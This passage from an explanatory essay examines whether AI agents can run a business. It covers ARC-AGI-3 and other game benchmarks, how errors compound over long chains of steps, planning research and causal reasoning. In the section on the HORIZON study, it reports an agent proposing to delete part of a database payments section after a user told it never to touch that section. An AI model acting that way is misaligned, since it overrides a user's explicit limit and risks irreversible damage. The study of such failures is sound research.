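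Developers had the chance to provide that practice. The foundation released the first preview games in July 2025 and 25 public games in March 2026, and a developer could generate thousands of imitations. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier sets of puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers that ARC files use for colours, although the prompt didn't mention them.

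The private games partly protect against this, because the designers gave them different and more varied mechanics from the public ones, so memorised solutions would be useless. Practice could still teach general habits for this kind of game, such as trying every key once, looking for a counter and expecting each level to add a rule. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's own competition with a purpose-built system that runs offline, scoring 72.56%. Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 preview, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions changed the screen.

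The best evidence on the effect of practice comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with the model having been trained on data from the genre.

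Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game may be an accident. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less. He compared this to programming, where models first mastered the popular tests, then became more widely useful as developers added harder and more varied ones.

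If Ning's comparison is right, enough varied practice on a genre produces some general ability, so the two are hard to separate. The private scores show that the best models can learn the rules of a small grid game they haven't seen before. Witness suggests that this skill weakens as games differ more from the ARC format, though the published comparison is from July and doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models. Models that score almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 could still find a different kind of game difficult.

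### A longer and more obscure game

Earthborne Rangers is a card game in which the player explores a wilderness, meets creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Epoch AI tests models on a part of the game that takes a person two to four hours to play and can take dozens of attempts to master. The models receive the rulebook, a card database and a map, so they don't have to discover the rules, but they do have to learn how to play well.

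In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game 30 times in a row. Epoch told them that only the last six games would count and encouraged them to take notes. All three showed very little sign of improvement and stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Their starting level was reasonable, since Epoch guesses that a new human player would achieve between zero and eight. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

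One weakness was tactical. When a creature harms the player, cards leave the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck is the player's health, time and resources at once. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to harm and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, often because they pursued objectives before dealing with threats. They didn't correct this over 30 games.

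The models also explored too little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch counted 32 basic types of deck. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and one model used the same type in all of them.

The models had enough practice to do better. If luck changes the score by about two objectives from game to game, and a good deck adds four, the statistical test from the distributor example needs only 16 × 2²/4² = 4 games with each deck. A model could have compared six decks in 24 practice games.

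The models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives when Epoch gave them a strategy guide. A later guide from Epoch, with more specific step-by-step instructions, helped more. The models were therefore better at using good lessons than at working them out themselves. In a company, an agent like this would benefit from an experienced manager's instructions but might repeat its own mistakes for months.

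These results don't show that a model can master ARC-AGI-3 and still fail to learn Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and all three models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Epoch also used a simple harness, although a few trials with code execution and with commercial coding agents brought no significant improvement. A newer model might learn from its 30 games. To do so, it would have to compare whole strategies, even though luck affects the results and hours of play can separate a choice from its result. ARC-AGI-3 hardly requires this kind of comparison.

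### From new games to new markets

Togelius and his colleagues make a good case that failure in a new game predicts failure in the real world. Success in a new game is much weaker evidence of real-world success, because a new game can still be far simpler than a market.

The best models can now explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its goal and drop a wrong theory in fewer moves than most people need. An agent entering the hospital market needs all of these abilities, and in March 2026 there was good reason to doubt that models had them. Togelius's standard of tens of hours of play is still a harder test, and so is the kind of work the foundation is now designing ARC-AGI-4 for. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will require new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

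The foundation did not call its own result artificial general intelligence, partly because, as Buntz reports, the games are bounded and deterministic. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same state always has the same effect, so an agent can find out what five keys do in about five moves. But one hospital may accept an offer that another refuses because of a budget freeze the founder never hears about. Even her simple test of two sales emails needed hundreds of recipients, and she may not have that many hospitals to write to. Choosing better experiments reduces the number of trials but can't remove the noise in their results.

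Like older games, ARC-AGI-3 gives immediate feedback and lets the player restart. In the real world, a hospital may take nine months to reject a proposal, and its staff will remember a bad first meeting.

Institutions write down many of their rules, which is an advantage over unfamiliar games. A language model can read a hospital's purchasing policy, and may have seen hundreds like it in training. But written rules may not be enough, since models given the complete rulebook for Earthborne Rangers still played poorly. The hospital's policy might require three quotes and a certificate of accuracy. It won't include the fact that the head pharmacist makes the real decision, or that she stopped trusting small suppliers after one of them went bankrupt. An agent would have to infer this from a few polite, deliberately ambiguous conversations, a difficulty that doesn't arise when working out what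 a key does on an ARC-AGI-3 grid.

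## Errors in long chains of steps

An agent that has worked out how a hospital buys equipment still has to make the sale. It has to find the head pharmacist, arrange a trial, get a certificate of accuracy, write a quote and answer the purchasing department, and most of these steps depend on earlier ones. A language model has seen each kind of step many times in training, but probably never this exact sequence, so it has to combine what it learned about each one. Training can't cover every sequence, because even 20 kinds of step allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps.

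A long plan can fail because the agent chose the wrong steps (a planning error) or because it made a mistake while carrying out the right ones (an execution error). Small execution errors add up quickly over a long chain, even though execution looks easier than planning.

### How errors multiply

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and a single failure ruins the whole task. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

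$$P = p^n$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun made this kind of argument in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token.

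Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step can allow much longer chains. At an accuracy of *p* per step, a chain that succeeds half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, yet it allows chains ten times as long.

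The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.99 and the system catches a fraction *r* = 0.9 of its errors, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it catches none. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. At 1,000 steps, however, the chance of success falls to 37% again.

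Real chains break these assumptions in ways that can help or hurt. Errors are often correlated. If an agent with a 1% error rate made all its errors in the one run in 100 where it misread the price list, the other 99 runs would be flawless. But correlation also makes errors harder to catch, because an agent that misread the price list while writing a quote will probably misread it again while checking the quote. Some errors can't be undone, such as signing a bad contract or sending an email that insults a customer. But many errors don't matter, and if only ten of the 100 steps can ruin the sale, the agent will make the sale about 90% of the time even if it corrects no errors.

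### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with METR's 50% time horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than two minutes.

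This simple model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The model fitted people's results less well. People completed half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so the model predicts that they would complete less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but warned that combining the results of people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

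Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and λ sets the overall time scale. With κ = 1 the failure rate is constant, as Ord had proposed, and with κ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026. But Hamilton's curve fitted no better than METR's, and its estimate of the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability, was a twentieth of METR's. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long that horizon is for these agents.

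The failure rate may only appear to fall as a task goes on. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can never rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

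Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a similar two-hour task once. In the example, both happen 41% of the time. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to succeed. Zhao found this pattern in all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it appeared in nine of the ten strongest models, but in none of them when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The pattern could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing agents on several lengths of the same task.

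Much of the failure is also consistent across repeated runs of the same task. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from *p<sup>n</sup>*.

### Puzzles that get longer but not harder

METR's longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in many ways. Puzzles allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can add steps without adding new rules.

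In 2023 Nouha Dziri and others tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that requires combining the answers to smaller problems. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training and had not learned a general procedure. They also gave theoretical reasons to expect errors to grow rapidly with the number of steps. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, because today's models write out long reasoning before they answer and can run a program to multiply.

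Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out their reasoning. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at around eight (255 moves), and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Giving the models the solution method did not help. Near the point where their accuracy reached zero, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

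In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the experiment had partly measured something other than the models' ability to solve the puzzles. He calculated that the list of moves for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and noted that models sometimes said they were stopping to keep the answer short. Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but models still got zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same objection. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

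These objections explain only some of the failures. Models failed at the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledges, and Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with ten. A constant error rate per step would not reliably produce that difference. Writing the program shows that a model has the method, and an agent that can run code needs nothing more. The founder of the sensor company can send invoices with a program, but nobody can write one that negotiates with a hotel chain.

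### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all of the models got the first turn right. But when answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

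The model's accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the researchers tested whether earlier mistakes caused the decline. They replaced the model's past answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. A language model learns to continue text as it usually continues, so a record full of wrong sums may make another wrong sum more likely. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

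Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. It also let models complete far longer chains. In a test where models added up the numbers assigned to many words in a single turn, large models that answered directly could handle no more than six words, while GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 at 80% accuracy. Under the *p<sup>n</sup>* model, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Sinha and colleagues note that a model could add these numbers in groups, so the test may overstate how well it handles steps that must be done in sequence.

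Later work has tested stricter chains. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing MD5, a short fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, with repeated calculations to make the arithmetic reliable. A single wrong bit in this procedure almost always spoils the result. By contrast, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of other text into a long task damaged a model's running count far more than its work on each separate item. An agent that handles customers' emails between the steps of a plan faces frequent interruptions of this kind.

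### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning, and had each call produce one move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so earlier confusion could not build up. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. At each step, it kept requesting answers, each counted as a vote, until one move was three votes ahead of every other.

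If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A system that makes one error in 1,000 answers has practically no chance of completing a million moves without voting. If it votes on each move until one answer leads by two votes, its chance is 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

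Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers that to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With 12 pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and asking for one move per call, with voting, solved it in 16% of runs.

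The researchers raised this to 56% by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. A bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which can't be detected from a single step. The steps that were hardest also differed between models, so a second model might catch errors that repeated votes from the first would confirm.

Both systems started with the solution and a task already divided into steps, each with one right answer. The founder's main difficulty is finding a solution and dividing it into steps.

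### Can current models make the plan?

For years, language models did badly at formal planning, in which the starting position, the goal and the exact effects of every action are written in code. In an updated version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) showed that this has changed. They tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight areas, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and running lifts, and used a program to check every plan.

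| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

In the last column, random strings replaced words such as "truck" and "drive", so a model could not use what it had read about trucks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with this change. It sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, but it also performed well in the four areas where it recognised none. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini was still much weaker than the conventional planners in some areas, including Sokoban, and the models used far more computing power than the planners did.

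These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can't plan, and models have improved since. But every problem listed all the possible actions, with effects that were certain to follow. A founder would have to write such a list herself for the hotel contract, and most of its entries would be guesses.

### Planning in large units

The founder plans the hotel contract in units such as "get the certificate", "run a trial" and "agree a price" rather than individual emails, and works out the details of each unit when she gets to it. This is hierarchical planning, and it greatly reduces search. A plan of 12 steps with three options at each step has 531,441 versions. If she can divide it into three parts of four steps, each ending at a known subgoal, she has to compare only 3 × 81 = 243 sequences.

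Planning in large units also keeps errors from spreading. If the testing laboratory closes, she can find another one without changing the rest of the plan. The certificate either arrives or doesn't, so she can check that she has it before she moves on. But if she chooses the wrong subgoals, carrying out each part perfectly won't help her.

AlphaZero searched one move at a time and didn't need such units, because its network could estimate who would win without playing out the rest of the game. A single move in Go can also change that estimate noticeably, while one email hardly changes a company's prospects.

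Researchers have long tried to get reinforcement learning systems to form larger units of action themselves. In 1999 Sutton and two colleagues defined an "option" as a policy for part of a task and a rule for when to stop, which lets a system choose "leave the room" instead of a single movement. Later systems learned options from reward alone, which does little to favor dividing a task the way a person would, and the options often shrank to single steps or one option grew to cover the whole task.

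Language models avoid much of this problem because people's writing is full of ready-made units. A model asked how to win a hotel contract will readily list sensible stages. It is less clear whether models can work out which stages are unavoidable in an unfamiliar problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 fairly small open models on 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change. They were hardly any better at judging whether a goal could be reached, or at identifying the intermediate states every successful plan must pass through. Keeping lists of explored states and dead ends in files seldom helped either.

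The largest of these models had 27 billion weights, so the strongest models may not share the weakness. Gemini's results suggest that it can usually find a route to the goal, but a model can find one route without knowing which steps every route includes. For the sensor company, every route includes getting a certificate, because no hotel chain will buy without one, so a founder who knows this should apply for it now.

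### Where agents break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents plan and act in more realistic settings. Its test, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

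As tasks got longer, success rates stayed fairly stable or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after only small extensions on websites, and later in operating systems and databases. The robot tasks became much harder with almost any extension. If every step had the same independent chance of error, success would fall most steeply at the start, so a plateau followed by a collapse suggests that something gets worse as the task goes on.

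The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. About 72% involved the environment, the instructions, planning or the build-up of earlier errors. The rest came from limited memory, forgotten instructions or false assumptions. Bad sub-plans and forgotten instructions became more important as tasks grew longer. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch the payments section of a database. The agent later proposed deleting part of that section during a clean-up, although the instruction was still in its context.

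The sorting of failures by cause is less certain than the drop in success. The researchers compared the language model's sorting with a person's on only 40 failures. The two agreed well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but two human experts scored only 0.61 with each other. A single failure can also have several causes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, and recommend better hierarchical planning, checks during execution and memory that brings old instructions back to attention. Their experiment doesn't test the first claim directly, because it covers only one generation of models. The recommendations are sensible whether or not the claim is true, and developers already build some of them into their harnesses.

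### A flaw in neural networks or a lack of reliability?

Some researchers see these failures as a structural flaw. They think a network that predicts one token at a time learns which steps usually follow which, but never learns a procedure it can apply for as long as necessary. Dziri's results fit this view, as does models' tendency to repeat their own errors. Pushkin and Abbé also cite a 2023 finding that models did worse on combined questions than their success on the separate parts would predict, and that this gap did not shrink in larger models.

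Other researchers treat long chains as an engineering problem. Meyerson and colleagues compare them to computers and communication networks, which also run on parts that sometimes fail, and which work because they detect and correct the errors. Their million correct moves came from a model that would have had no chance of making them on its own. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, "not inherent properties of transformers", the type of network behind nearly all language models.

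The evidence increasingly supports the engineering view. GPT-5 has added up 2,000 numbers and written a valid plan of 1,729 steps, so predicting one token at a time does not make long chains impossible. METR's rising time horizons also support this view, since under Ord's original model each doubling of the horizon means half as many failures per minute of work.

But an agent can correct an error only if it recognises the wrong step while it can still undo the damage. This is often possible in software, where a test can fail within seconds and the programmer can restore the previous version. In a company, an agent can compare an invoice with the order before sending it, but a price that is too low may look fine until the contract has run for a year. If the same model checks the price again, it may only repeat its mistake, as happened on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping.

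The share of its errors that an agent catches therefore matters as much as the number it makes. If it caught half of its errors instead of nine in ten, the chain of 100 steps would succeed 61% of the time instead of 90%. Nobody has measured this share for the decisions involved in running a company. A founder can still improve her odds by checking the few steps that can't be undone. If a project has 20 such steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. If she catches nine in ten of the errors before they take effect, the success rate rises to 98%.

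## Knowing what an action would change

To stop a bad decision before it takes effect, an agent has to predict what the decision would change. A company's records can be misleading about this, because whatever prompted the company to act may also have caused the result.

Suppose the sensor company has busy and slow weeks equally often. It sells 100 sensors in a busy week and 50 in a slow one, whether it advertises or not. The founder tends to advertise when restaurants are already asking about sensors, so she does it in 80% of busy weeks and 20% of slow ones. In 100 typical weeks, her records would look like this:

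| | Busy weeks (100 sold) | Slow weeks (50 sold) | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| With advertising | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Without advertising | 10 | 40 | 60 |

A network trained on these records would correctly predict higher sales in weeks with advertising. An agent that used that prediction to choose its actions would advertise every week and gain nothing, because the advertising has no effect.

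### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, who thought that learning from statistics alone faces severe limits, divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. The lowest is observing, which includes questions such as how much the company sells in weeks when it happens to advertise. We can read the answer, 90, directly from the records.

The next level is intervening. How much would the company sell if it advertised regardless of the circumstances? Pearl marks the difference with an operator called do:

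$$E[\text{sales} \mid \text{ad}] = 90 \qquad E[\text{sales} \mid do(\text{ad})] = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75$$

Here do(ad) means that someone sets the advertising directly, which cuts its usual link to how busy the week is. Deliberately not advertising also gives 75, so advertising has no effect. The founder could discover this by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to advertise. By the statistical standard from the distributor example, detecting a real gap of 30 sales would take about 11 weeks with advertising and 11 without. Detecting a gap of 10 would take about 100 weeks of each.

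The highest level is imagining what would have happened otherwise in a case that is already over, as when someone asks which decision made a company fail. Even a perfect experiment may not answer such a question. Suppose a company phones a random half of its customers before their contracts end, and half of the customers in each group renew. The calls may have affected nobody, or they may have won over every customer who was going to leave and annoyed every customer who was going to stay into leaving. Both explanations fit the results, but a customer who got a call and left would have left anyway under the first and stayed under the second.

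### Why more records don't help

The founder's records of advertising and sales would look the same at a very different company, where she tosses a coin to decide whether to advertise, and advertising raises the chance of selling 100 sensors from 20% to 80%. At that company, advertising would add 30 sales a week. Using a larger network or a thousand more years of the same records would not make it possible to distinguish the two companies.

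Recording more facts helps only up to a point. If the founder also notes which weeks were busy, she can compare busy weeks with and without advertising and see that advertising made no difference. This assumes that busy weeks lead to advertising. If advertising makes weeks busy, the records could look the same, but comparing busy weeks only with each other would hide the entire effect. She has to know which came first, and the records may not include that. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that observations are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

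This is the basis of Pearl's argument against deep learning. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his claim that a system stays at the lowest level as long as it optimises some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". If he is right, a better training objective won't get it past that level either.

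### How games avoid the problem

AlphaZero chose its own moves in self-play, so every game was an experiment. It also had the whole board as input, so no hidden factor could influence both its choice of move and the result. Its search repeatedly returned to the same position to try different moves. To make the same comparison, the founder would have to live through one week twice, once with advertising and once without. A simulator that restores the same position and random numbers gives exact answers even to counterfactual questions, the highest level in Pearl's hierarchy.

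In games with hidden information, the rules usually specify what could be hidden and how. A poker program isn't given its opponent's cards, but it can calculate the odds of each hand from the contents of the deck. But the founder may have no idea that a fire at a rival's factory, rather than her new website, brought in this month's customers.

A system that learns from records of people's games can mistake a correlation for a cause. Strong chess players seldom give up a queen unless it helps them win, so a network trained only on their games might associate giving up a queen with winning. AlphaStar also learned from human games, but it then played its own and could learn which of its habits led to losses.

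Many experiments in a company are expensive or can be run only once, so the founder sees the result of only one choice. If she turns down an investor, she never sees what the company would have done with the money.

### Can a system learn about causes from text?

A language model trained on text can say that advertising often follows demand and explain why the founder's table is misleading. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that such answers show no causal understanding. Text contains causal facts as ordinary sentences, so a model can learn that "smoking", "causes" and "cancer" go together the way it learns any other correlation. The paper suggested that models succeed at causal questions when their training text contained the relevant facts, and found that the models of the time were weak even at reciting those facts.

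Today's models know far more than earlier ones, but that alone doesn't refute the argument, since a model that only got better at reciting text would also know more. The founder also can't learn from recited knowledge whether her own advertisements sell her sensors.

Lampinen and colleagues questioned a different step in the argument. Training text describes experiments, repairs and their results, as well as things that happened to occur together. A written account of an experiment still gives evidence of what the action caused, even to a reader who didn't run it. A network might therefore learn from text how to investigate, and later find particular causes by acting.

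They tested this with a network that learned only by copying an expert program, without ever acting itself. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used what it had found to raise one chosen variable as far as possible. In all of the training episodes, D had no influence on E. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best policy significantly better than they matched simple rules based on correlation.

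Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these, but it could still find the third when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results show that passive training can teach a system how to discover causes. The network still had to intervene during the test, so they don't show that a system can discover causes without acting. The causal systems were also small and had no loops, whereas in a company advertising may raise sales, which then pay for more advertising. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems will develop more robust strategies if they learn partly by acting.

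### What a capable agent must know

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes well with a large enough set of changed conditions. This holds whatever the agent's design or training.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the company decides each week whether to build extra sensors. Building them earns $100 if demand is high and loses $100 if it is low, so it is worthwhile when the chance of high demand is above 50%. The agent is told that with probability *q* the city will order extra kitchen inspections, and that otherwise a rival will give sensors away, which guarantees low demand. If inspections lead to high demand with probability *p*, the overall chance of high demand is *qp*. An agent that starts building extra sensors when *q* reaches 5/9 is acting as if *p* were 0.5/(5/9), or 0.9. By asking enough questions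 like this, we can work out which causes matter to the agent's goal and how strong they are. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to any relevant variable and with mixtures of those changes, though it may know what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its reward. Building extra stock fits this second assumption, but advertising and setting prices don't. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can work without it.

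The result supports Pearl's view that robust action requires causal knowledge, and gives no reason to think that deep learning can't acquire it. But it also doesn't show that any existing training method produces a robust agent. If the training data don't settle what causes what, as with the founder's table, no method can produce a robust agent from those data alone.

A later theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then contains an estimate of the probability *P* of each result of each action, with an error of at most

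$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent succeeds at goals of up to 201 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent, the theorem limits the error in its probability estimates. For an event with a probability of 50%, the estimate can be wrong by no more than seven percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat a rare disaster as impossible and still be within the theorem's limit.

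This result holds only for agents that pursue long-term goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can choose perfectly without learning these probabilities, so success at short tasks is weak evidence that a system has a world model.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. Running a company breaks two of these assumptions, because the founder doesn't see everything and the company can't get back from bankruptcy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. Neither result shows that an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

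Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. If an agent can predict how each of its actions will affect next week's website visits and orders, it can pursue any mixture of the two without knowing whether visits lead to orders. But when a search engine changes its rankings and the visits collapse, the agent needs to know whether visits lead to orders.

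### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

A network can predict very accurately without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the masses of the planet and its star and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

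Fitting a formula to the network's answers gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass and did not include distance. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for continuing orbits, and these were useless for calculating forces.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello when they trained networks to predict moves and then had them reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned what they needed to predict moves and not much else. Similarly, a network that forecasts a company's sales accurately could be a poor guide to setting its prices.

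*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few changes could fix the failure with orbits. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had, when it was given a long history of positions, and to represent Newton's forces when it was given only the most recent ones.

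A network trained to predict the next item in a sequence can therefore still learn the right law. But the researchers already knew the law, so they could choose a design to suit it. In Newton's physics, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next. Nobody knows how much history an agent needs to understand the market for sensors, where a customer may remember a late delivery for years.

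### Agents that choose their own experiments

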